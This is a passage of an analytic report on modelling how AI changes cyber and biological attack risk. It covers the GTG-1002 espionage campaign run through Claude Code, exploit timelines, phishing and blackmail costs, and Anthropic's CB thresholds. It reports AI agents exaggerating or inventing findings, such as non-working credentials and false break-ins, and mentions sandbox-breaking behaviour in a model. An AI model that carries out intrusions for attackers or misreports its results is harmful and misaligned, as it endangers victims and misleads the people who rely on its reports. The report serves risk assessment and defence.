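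### The GTG-1002 campaign

A real campaign gives some idea of how much time AI can save attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that the group was using Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, to break into organisations. The group targeted about 30, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

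Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, often on several targets at once. People chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the AI worked on a victim's database for two to six hours and needed five to twenty minutes of a person's time.

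If staff time had been the only limit, the same people could have made five to ten times as many attempts by doing only 10% to 20% of the work on each. Anthropic does not report how many organisations the group attacked before it used AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much its activity increased. The AI often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The attackers therefore had to spend some of the time they had saved checking its results.

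Extra attempts may also succeed less often than the original ones. If the extortionists used AI agents to make five times as many attempts, but their success rate fell from 5% to 2%, they would succeed 200 times a year instead of 100. Harm would double, but an analyst who changed only the number of attempts would expect it to rise fivefold.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, and over the following ten days banned the accounts it identified. Attackers using an open-weight model would not face this risk, although their victims could still notice them.

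### From a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation

Another measure of attackers' speed is how soon they exploit a software flaw after its developer releases a patch to fix it. Google's researchers estimated the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means exploitation began before the patch was available.

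AI probably explains little of this fall. By 2024, when AI systems were still poor at difficult hacking tasks, the average had already dropped by 64 of the 70 days. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. A few extreme cases can also make an average negative. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is −7 days.

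Criminals have also found ways to save time without AI. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand over access to others. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An analyst who saw only these two figures might easily have attributed the drop to AI.

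The evidence that AI has an effect is stronger in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

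The researchers think most of the growth comes from flaws that were already public, and say it is "possible" that AI makes these easier or more efficient to exploit. But the number of newly disclosed flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers had more to choose from. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. An analyst can't convert the figures directly into attempts per year, because they count flaws, and attackers may use one flaw against a single victim or thousands.

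A security researcher writes in the SC Media commentary *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* that his team used Claude Code to turn a newly released patch into a working exploit in 51 minutes. The team had prepared in advance, and a person had to help when the AI got stuck. He estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days, but nobody tested this.

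Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it before the public patch. If attackers can do the same, measurements that start from the patch will understate the time AI saves them.

However, attackers don't always start immediately. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an investigation by the security company GreyNoise into attacks on PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker started work four days after the public warning, got from an empty workspace to the first victim in less than four hours, and eventually compromised at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. If AI had made the technical work instant, it would have saved at most four more of the roughly 100 hours between the warning and the first intrusion.

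Faster exploitation can increase harm even if the number of attempts stays the same, because attackers reach more systems before their owners install the patch. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the patch every 30 days. An exploit that takes 30 days to develop will then work on 50% of the original targets, while one that takes a day will work on 98%. If defenders patched twice as fast, the slower exploit would work on 25% of the targets and the faster one on 95%. Analysts should enter the effect of faster exploitation as a higher success rate.

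## Lower costs in money, labour and expertise

Besides spending time, attackers pay for tools and computing, do work that could earn them a wage elsewhere, and need expertise that takes years to learn or money to hire. The risk equation has no term for cost, but cost affects several of its parameters. If an attack becomes cheaper, more people can afford it, each of them can afford more attempts, and some targets that were too poor to justify an attack become worth attacking.

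AI can separately reduce the money, labour and expertise an attack requires. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) describes all three reductions for spear phishing, the sending of deceptive emails tailored to the recipient. The model GPT-3.5 could write such an email for less than a cent, spared the attacker the effort of writing it, and let people with few skills produce convincing text.

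### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worthwhile when the probability of success times the gain exceeds the cost. If an attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success must bring in more than $10,000 for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the cost falls to $100, the gain only has to exceed $1,000.

The number of targets that become profitable when attacks cost less depends on how many low-value targets there are for each high-value one. Suppose the number of targets worth at least *V* dollars to an attacker is 100 million divided by *V*. Then 100,000 targets are worth at least $1,000 and 1 million are worth at least $100, so cutting the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $100 makes ten times as many targets profitable. If the number fell in proportion to 1/*V*² instead, the same cut would make a hundred times as many profitable.

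Attackers' takings would rise much less than the number of targets, because the new targets are poorer. The 90,000 new targets are worth about $230 million in total, compared with about $790 million for the original 10,000 if the ten richest are worth $10 million each. If attackers try every profitable target once and succeed 10% of the time, their takings rise from $79 million to $102 million, or 29%. An analyst who multiplied attempts by ten and left the gain per success unchanged would expect takings of $790 million.

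Victims can lose far more than attackers gain, so harm might rise by more than 29%. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, put the losses from the WannaCry worm at more than $4 billion, though victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Halstead and Righetti estimated the losses at $1 billion.

Murphy and Stone focus mainly on "trailing-edge organizations", companies with old software and few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that many such companies escape attack because attackers have too little to gain. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS of the economic effects of AI-powered cyberattacks, similarly suggests that small and foreign firms may suffer the heaviest losses.

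The simple rule leaves out some of the constraints on attackers. Murphy and Stone point out that attacks have needed people at many stages and that trained attackers are scarce, partly because legal software jobs pay well. They add that the threat of prison deters some attackers. If the number of trained people limits attacks, making 90,000 more targets profitable won't produce 90,000 more attempts. But AI could do some of the work and guide beginners through the rest. It could also remove clues that help investigators identify an attacker, such as working hours and reused tools.

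The threat of arrest can greatly weaken the effect of lower costs. A 1% chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each attempt. If the other costs then fall from $1,000 to $100, the total falls only from $2,000 to $1,100, and the number of profitable targets rises 1.8-fold instead of tenfold. The increase would be larger if AI also made attackers harder to identify.

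When attacks become cheaper, defenders also have to block a larger share of them to make attacking unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the required share from the same rule. Attacks become unprofitable when the probability of blocking them exceeds 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of an attack and *b* is the benefit of a successful one. If a successful attack is worth $10,000, a defender has to block more than 90% of attacks that cost $1,000, but more than 99% of those that cost $100.

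### Attackers who do not want money

The rule fits ideological attackers badly. Nobody knows what dollar value a terrorist puts on a successful attack, so an analyst could get almost any answer by changing the assumed value. For these attackers, cost works more like a budget limit. A group with $20,000 can afford an attack that costs $15,000 but not one that costs $50,000. Cutting the cost from $15,000 to $5,000 doesn't change whether the group can attack, but it lets the group afford four attempts instead of one.

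States may care little about what an attack costs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes criminals who maximise profit from states preparing to disrupt an enemy and attackers who only want to cause disruption. Its model implies that high costs steer most attackers away from the shared AI systems that many financial firms might depend on, but do little to deter those who would cause the worst damage. If that is right, records of ordinary cybercrime are a poor guide to the chance of a financial catastrophe, and making attacks cheaper might double the number of frauds while leaving that chance almost unchanged.

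### Google DeepMind's cost framework

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed proposal for measuring uplift as a reduction in cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They want to track the price of a basket of typical cyberattacks, and they compare this to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary purchases.

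To choose the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, made by actors from over 20 countries and catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and attacks that overload a service, and divided each into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard description published by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The cases are useful for choosing what to test because they show where attackers tried AI, but they don't show whether AI saved them any money.

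Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as an attack stage that takes at least 10% of the total resources. To find the bottlenecks, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two cases and estimated the working days and direct expenses for every stage, assuming a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. A second expert then checked or independently estimated each case. The researchers converted the working days into money using a salary of $500,000 a year.

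| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious program) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control (directing the program remotely) | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
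| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The figures in the last row depend heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the average cost of that stage falls to $16,500 and its share to 11%.

The stages that AI does not make cheaper limit the total saving, just as the stages it does not speed up limit the time saved. In an attack with these average shares, making weaponization free would cut the total cost by 36%. Making reconnaissance free as well would cut it by 55%, leaving almost half the original cost. The tenfold fall in the earlier example would require large savings at nearly every stage.

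The dollar figures also depend on the assumed salary. At 2,080 working hours a year, a $500,000 salary comes to $240 an hour, which may be far more than a criminal elsewhere could earn. The shares are more reliable than the totals because changing the salary affects all the labour-intensive stages alike.

Rodriguez and colleagues sort AI's effects into three categories:

- **Capability uplift** enables more people to carry out sophisticated attacks.
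- **Throughput uplift** increases the speed and scale of attacks.
- **Novel risks from autonomous systems** are new threats that arise when AI agents can carry out parts of an attack themselves.

In the risk equation, capability uplift mostly raises the number of actors and their chance of success at each step, throughput uplift raises the number of attempts per actor, and novel risks can add attack routes. Reducing the money, labour or expertise an attack requires can contribute to all three. Murray and colleagues used these categories to check that their cyber scenarios covered the different ways AI helps attackers.

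The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 8 easy ones but only 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 6% on exploiting software flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at greater scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

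The framework calls for a "cost differential score" that combines the savings at each stage. The published results are solve rates and a chart of where savings seem likely, with no estimate of the money saved. The 11 solved challenges don't show how much cheaper an attack has become. The tested model is also old, and Anthropic's newer data suggest that expertise is becoming less of a barrier. Anthropic rated 33% of the actors using AI for cyber operations as medium or high risk in the first half of its study period and 56% in the second, less than a year later. It says attackers no longer need to be among the most sophisticated to work across all stages of an attack. The ratings come from the company's own scoring system, though, and the share could also have risen because the company got better at spotting dangerous users.

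### What AI-written phishing costs

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured both the cost and the success rate of phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive marketing messages. Of those who got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on its link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts and also for emails by an AI system that researched the recipients itself. Researching and writing a comparable email took about 34 minutes by hand, while the AI did it for about four cents.

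*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier cost analysis by some of the same researchers, had only assumed that AI could research victims at negligible cost. Heiding and colleagues built a system that did so, and they used its costs to estimate profit. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, that each payment is worth $136, and that the attacker could otherwise earn the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. Their figures imply the following for a single email:

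| | Human expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54% | 54% |
| Attacker's time | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Value of that time | $2.74 | $0.09 |
| Computing and email costs | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Total cost | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Expected takings | $1.73 | $1.72 |

The human expert loses about a dollar per email and would do better in an ordinary job. The AI user makes $1.58 per email, or about $95 an hour after allowing for lost wages. The chance of success is the same, so the difference comes entirely from cost. An attacker would first have to build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would take 260 hours of work, or $16,120. The attacker would recover that cost after about 10,000 emails.

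The profits are much less certain than the savings in time. Heiding and colleagues took the 2.35% from legitimate marketing because they found no credible figure for crime. With their lower value of 0.6%, the system breaks even only after about 54,000 emails. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so they say their estimates are probably too high. If collecting each payment took two hours, the profit would fall from $95 to about $34 an hour. It could fall further as people and companies learned to recognise the new emails.

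The price of AI now makes very little difference to the total in the table. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that writing each email costs $0.002 to $0.004. Even if AI could also do the research for that price, the total would fall only from 14 cents to about 10, because most of the remaining cost is the attacker's own minute of work.

### The price of AI-run attacks

More difficult attacks cost more, but the sums are still modest. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI systems, proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one example from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a leading model solved a hacking challenge in only 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. On another challenge, the model succeeded in 4.2% of runs at $40.18 each, or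 $965 per success.

This measure restates the attacker's decision rule. If probability times gain must exceed cost, then the gain must exceed cost divided by probability. If the real attack resembled the test, a criminal who expected to gain $5,000 would find both of these attacks profitable, although success rates alone would make the AI system look almost useless.

The cost per success also depends on how long testers let each run continue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and Irregular gave AI agents much larger budgets than usual. The institute's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, and the agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Cost per success first fell as the budget grew,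 then rose because the extra money went to runs that were already making no progress. With invented figures, a $1 run that succeeds 1% of the time costs $100 per success, a $10 run that succeeds 20% of the time costs $50, and a $40 run that succeeds half the time costs $80.

AI agents can also be cheaper than professionals. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested two versions of an agent called ARTEMIS that found similar numbers of flaws. One cost $18.21 an hour and the other $59. American penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, earn an average of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. ARTEMIS sometimes reported break-ins that had not happened, so someone would have to be paid to check its results.

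*Mako* (2026) reports a still lower price of $4.61 per solved target for an AI system that attacks websites. The targets came from a benchmark whose designers had put a flaw in each one. On the real internet, an attacker also pays for attempts on sites with no flaw that the system can find. If only one site in 50 had such a flaw and every attempt cost the same, the price would be about $230 per success. Active defenders would raise the price further. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, recommend including such defenders in tests because the simpler settings have become too easy for AI agents.

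A criminal group that uses AI still has other costs. SaferAI's researchers cite a 2021 estimate that some ransomware groups, which lock victims' data and demand payment, spend at least $100,000 a month on staff, servers, tools and other services. They consider the figure questionable because the type of group it describes is unclear. Some groups also pay about 20% of each ransom to the supplier of their ransomware. AI that did all the staff's work would not reduce that share unless it could also replace the supplier.

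### Cost or likelihood as the unit of uplift

Murray and colleagues put more emphasis on the likelihood of each step, which they think may suit more kinds of risk than cost does. An analyst can estimate the probability that a step succeeds in a cyberattack, a biological attack or an accident, but an attacker's costs mean little in the case of an accident.

Many attacks were already possible for anyone willing to spend enough, which is a reason to measure AI's help by how much it lowers costs. The Rajneeshee cult in Oregon carried out a biological attack decades before language models existed, so asking whether AI makes such an attack possible misses most of what might change. A clearer example is the phishing experiment, in which AI and a human expert both achieved a 54% success rate, but AI cut the cost twentyfold. An analyst who compared only success rates would find no uplift and would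 miss the fall in cost.

The better measure depends largely on whether the attacker can try again. Suppose an attacker has $10,000, and each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 5% chance of success. One AI system halves the cost of an attempt, and another doubles its chance of success.

| | Attempts affordable | Expected successes | Chance of success if only one try is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
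| Half the cost | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Twice the success rate | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The two systems are equally useful to a criminal who can send thousands of emails or attack thousands of companies, but only the second helps a spy whose first failure would alert the target. Irregular likewise recommends cost as a measure for attackers who try many targets, but not for operations in which a failed attempt has serious consequences.

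Neither a success rate nor a cost per success is fully useful without the other. As the institute's results show, a success rate means little unless the tester reports how much money each run could use. A cost per success measured today may also be out of date within a year because AI prices fall, and skilled attackers may pay less than testers do. SaferAI's models account for lower costs through the numbers of actors and attempts, which the experts estimate by considering both scale and easier access, so adding a separate cost saving would count it twice. But the experts then have to work out in their heads how a lower price affects the number of attacks, and a measured cost would at least give them a starting point.

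### What money cannot buy, and cheaper alternatives

Cost is a poor measure when attackers lack something they can't buy. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need practical skill that comes only from months in a laboratory. They could try to hire a trained biologist, but anyone they approach might go to the police. AI can give some of the advice an expert would, without the risk of being reported, but it can't do the laboratory work. Murphy and Stone note that anyone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, whereas making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. Cheaper information is therefore likely to reduce the total cost of a cyberattack by a larger share than that of a biological weapon.

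Attackers also choose between methods, so a large saving on one may have no effect. Murphy and Stone observe that attacks on poorly defended companies often succeed because of late security updates or employees' mistakes and require no technical breakthrough. Suppose a criminal can break into such a company for $500 by a familiar method. If AI cuts the cost of a more sophisticated method from $50,000 to $5,000, the criminal will still use the familiar one.

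If AI does make the other method attractive, some of the harm from that method will replace harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 attackers each cause $50,000 of damage a year, or $5 million in total. AI then makes a different attack attractive, and 60 of them switch to it and cause $80,000 each. The AI-assisted attacks do $4.8 million of damage and the other 40 attackers still do $2 million, so the total rises to $6.8 million. The marginal risk is $1.8 million, and an analyst who attributed all the damage from AI-assisted attacks to AI would overstate it by a factor of almost three.

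The same reasoning applies to violence. In one of the sets of plots that Righetti used to estimate persistence, most lone attackers chose explosives. A person who wants to kill a few people has little reason to spend months on a virus, even if AI greatly reduces the money, labour and expertise required. Someone who wants to kill many thousands has fewer conventional alternatives, so the same reduction could determine whether that person attacks at all.

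## New attack routes and greater harm per attack

Doubling the number of attackers or their success rate doubles the harm they already cause. Multiplying baseline harm in this way fails for a route that nobody has used, because the baseline is zero. If an AI system opened a route that causes $50 million of harm a year, no uplift factor applied to last year's losses would predict that harm.

An uplift factor also means very little when the baseline, the harm without AI, is tiny. If an attack route causes $50 million of harm a year with AI, the factor is 50 when the baseline is $1 million and 5,000 when it is $10,000. Records of such small losses are rarely good enough to show which baseline is right, but the increase in harm is about $50 million either way.

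### Adding a route

Analysts can avoid the problem by giving each route its own term and adding the terms up:

total yearly harm = sum over all routes of (actors × attempts per actor × end-to-end success × harm per success)

The new term can overstate the net increase if some attackers switch from an old route, as in the earlier example. Suppose a new route in the extortion example attracts 1,500 people who cause $80,000 of harm each, or $120 million a year. If they are all newcomers, the total rises from $100 million to $220 million. If 500 of them have left the old route, where each caused $100,000 of harm, the total is $170 million and the marginal risk is $70 million.

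The added harm from a new attack route can even be negative, because attackers choose the route that pays them best, which may not be the one that hurts victims most. Shutting down a company for a week can cost it far more than the attacker earns, whereas blackmail mostly moves money from one person to another. If 500 extortionists switched to a form of blackmail that cost victims $40,000 per attacker instead of $100,000, and nobody else joined in, yearly harm would fall from $100 million to $70 million. These figures leave out the victims' distress.

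A different correction applies when the same attacker can try both routes in one attempt and the routes share a step. Suppose both routes start with the same hard step, which succeeds 10% of the time, and each then has its own easy step, which succeeds 90% of the time. Each route then works 9% of the time. Treating the routes as independent gives a 17% chance that at least one works, but the true figure is 9.9%, because an attacker who fails at the hard step fails on both. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of shared steps separately instead of combining the probabilities of whole routes.

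### Impossible, unprofitable or out of reach

A route can be "new" in several ways, and each calls for different evidence.

| The route before AI | What AI changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could make it work | The chance of success rises from zero | A demonstration that the whole sequence works |
| It worked but did not pay | Attempts rise from zero | Costs and expected takings per victim |
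| It worked only on small or weakly defended targets | Success rises against larger or better-defended targets | Tests against such targets, and data on their losses |

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, provide a good test of these distinctions. They argue that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same crude way and putting a lot of work into one valuable target. Language models could let them do both. For a criminal who wants money, they use this formula:

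value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Flaws in software with few users aren't proportionally cheaper to find, so criminals have mostly ignored such software. To see whether AI could change this, researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, three of high severity. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per high-severity flaw.

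The researchers still considered $90 per serious flaw too expensive. Companies with millions of users pay an average reward of $501 for a similar flaw, and a flaw in an obscure extension is presumably worth far less. The researchers also had to check the 54 reports by hand. If each check took half an hour at $60 an hour, the cost per serious flaw would rise to $630.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to find material that a criminal could use for blackmail. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails would cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee.

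A person could have read the emails or examined the extensions without AI, but few criminals would have found it worth the time. The researchers also used AI to find passwords in the same emails. It found over 600, about twice as many as an ordinary search tool, but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. They don't consider this a fundamentally new attack, and an analyst would enter it in a risk model as a higher profit from an existing route.

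Harm from an unprofitable attack route is hard to forecast because it can stay at zero for years while the cost of the attack falls, then jump once the attack becomes profitable. Suppose 1% of victims would pay $1,000 to keep something in their files private, so an attacker can expect $10 per victim. If reading each victim's files costs $20, or even $12, nobody tries. Once the cost falls to $8, the attack is profitable, and a criminal who controls 100,000 computers can take in $1 million. Forecasters could have anticipated this from the price of AI, but not from past losses. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at its launch, and better at finding the passwords.

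The criminal in this example could also use ransomware. If ransomware brings in $9 per victim and the criminal can only use one of the two schemes, blackmail has to cost less than $1 per victim to be the better choice. If the criminal can use both, the income from each is added together. Some ransomware groups already do this by locking files and threatening to publish them.

The prices in the paper are out of date, and so is its claim that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws in a company test. An engineer at Mozilla said it got roughly twice the results of the previous version when searching for flaws in the company's Firefox browser. AI may therefore help attackers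 reach well-defended targets as well as neglected ones. But finding a flaw is only one step of an attack, and defenders can use the same models. Mozilla used Mythos 5.2 to fix Firefox, and the engineer said each round had left fewer bugs to find.

### When larger targets come within reach

When attackers use an old route to reach larger targets, the data can show greater harm per success even if the attack itself hasn't changed. Suppose a successful extortion attack costs a large company $20 million and the usual victim $1 million, but attacks on large companies almost never work. AI then raises the success rate against large companies to 2%, and the extortionists redirect 200 of their 2,000 attempts to those companies.

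| Target | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual victims | 1,800 | 5% | 90 | $90 million |
| Large companies | 200 | 2% | 4 | $80 million |
| Total | 2,000 | 4.7% | 94 | $170 million |

The number of successful attacks falls from 100 to 94, but harm rises by 70%. AI improved the success rate against one group of targets, which analysts can see only if they model large and small targets separately. An analyst who looked only at averages would conclude that AI had made attacks slightly less likely to succeed and 80% more damaging.

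### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI could also make attacks more destructive. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes this from giving more people access to existing weapons. He expects language models mainly to widen access, by explaining and helping with work that only specialists can do now. Biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly raise the ceiling of harm, or the worst that the most capable attackers could do.

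He gives two reasons why the ceiling might rise. Some scientists have hypothesised that natural diseases face a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly, and design tools might overcome it. The tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to states. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. A more controllable weapon could increase both a state's willingness to attack and the harm from each successful attack.

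Increases in the number of attackers and in the harm per attack multiply only if the new attackers can also cause the greater harm. Suppose AI makes ten times as many people able to attack and makes a weapon four times as deadly. If everyone can use the deadlier weapon, expected harm rises 40-fold. If only the original attackers can, it rises 13-fold, because they cause four times the original harm and the new attackers add nine times the original harm.

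Sandbrink thinks language models could eventually make design tools usable by non-specialists, which would bring the result closer to 40. He also writes that design tools may lower barriers on their own if their designs start to work without laboratory testing, and that language models trained on biological data could become the most powerful design tools. An analyst should therefore classify an AI system by the parameters it changes instead of assuming that every language model widens access and every design tool raises the maximum harm.

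In 2023, Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative. There are many more tools now. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. But a count of tools doesn't measure whether any of them has increased the maximum harm an attack could cause.

### GovAI's virus-discovery scenario

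In Righetti's main AI scenario, AI helps people with laboratory work and planning. To estimate the effect of a higher ceiling on harm, he uses a second scenario in which AI also helps them find a more dangerous virus.

| Parameter or result | Main AI scenario | With virus discovery |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attempt by a capable person causes an epidemic | 20% | 30% |
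| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths a year | 14,000 | 52,000 |

The study's summary rounds the last figure to 50,000. The 90% range runs from about 4,000 to 985,000. Harm per success rises fourfold, while the chance of an epidemic rises by only about a quarter, so most of the extra deaths come from deadlier epidemics.

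Raising one parameter fourfold and another by 50% should increase expected deaths sixfold, but the published figure rises only 3.7-fold. This is probably because the published figures are medians. Righetti raises the top of the range for deaths in an epidemic from 10 million to 100 million and leaves the bottom at 100,000, which raises the average more than the median. Multiplying a 1.3% chance by 10 million deaths gives 130,000 deaths a year, two and a half times the published figure.

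The scenario assumes that a team of experts produces a virus design and a panel appointed by US security agencies judges it likely to be comparable to COVID-19. Nobody could safely test whether the panel was right. The designers are experts, but Righetti applies the higher death toll to attackers of every skill level. In his main AI scenario, biologists with doctorates make about 18% of the attempts. If only their epidemics became four times as deadly, expected deaths would rise by about 50% instead of quadrupling.

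The larger increase is more plausible if the discovery spreads. An expert might publish a dangerous result, or an AI system might piece one together from existing papers for anyone who asked. One discovery could then make attacks by all 981,000 people more dangerous, so the analyst needs to know how well the information can be kept secret as well as how good the AI system is at biology.

Righetti suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems this capable, because they leave out what a state or a well-funded organisation could do with the same systems.

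### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's safety policy similarly sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's evaluations, describes the threshold for known weapons, CB-1. An AI model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. In a risk model, such help mainly raises the number of people able to attack.

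CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, originally covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets the threshold only if it can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

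The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift might have been enough to meet the old one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. For example, a model that helped an existing team of experts work five times as fast could greatly increase the chance of a novel weapon without being able to replace any of them.

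Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It added safeguards, such as filters that check conversations as they happen, and considered the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Its newer model is broadly available as Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research tasks. Approved organisations can use the same model with looser restrictions as Mythos 5.2. An analyst therefore needs separate estimates of what the model can do and who can get its help.

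Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from exercises in which expert teams used the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

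If the graders are right, about 15 days of work took two days with AI help. That supports a risk model in which AI makes experts faster, but the low feasibility scores give no reason to assume that their projects would succeed. The scores also don't show how close the AI model came to the threshold. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks how much higher the results would have had to be to change it.

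### Routes that are not on the list

A sum over routes includes only the routes that somebody thought of. Murray and colleagues chose scenarios for their cyber models by combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations. They removed the implausible ones and favoured those that had been common in the past, with a few novel features for variety. They ended up with nine models.

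Searching for attack routes by historical frequency keeps the work manageable, but it tends to miss the routes that AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but think it may be justified when looking only 12 months ahead, because novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that time. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, where yearly losses come from many similar attacks, but much less so for catastrophes, where a single new route could account for most of the expected harm.

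One remedy is to add a reserve term for harm from missing routes, just as a leak term covers missing methods within a step. To estimate the reserve, an analyst could take a list of attack types from several years ago and check what share of today's harm comes from types not on it. If that share is 15% and the modelled routes add up to $200 million, the total should be about $235 million, so the reserve is about $35 million.

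Like a leak term, the reserve improves the estimate of uplift only if the analyst can say how AI changes it. If the reserve is $35 million both with and without the AI system, it cancels out of the marginal risk. For catastrophic attacks, there may also be no past losses from which to estimate a reserve.

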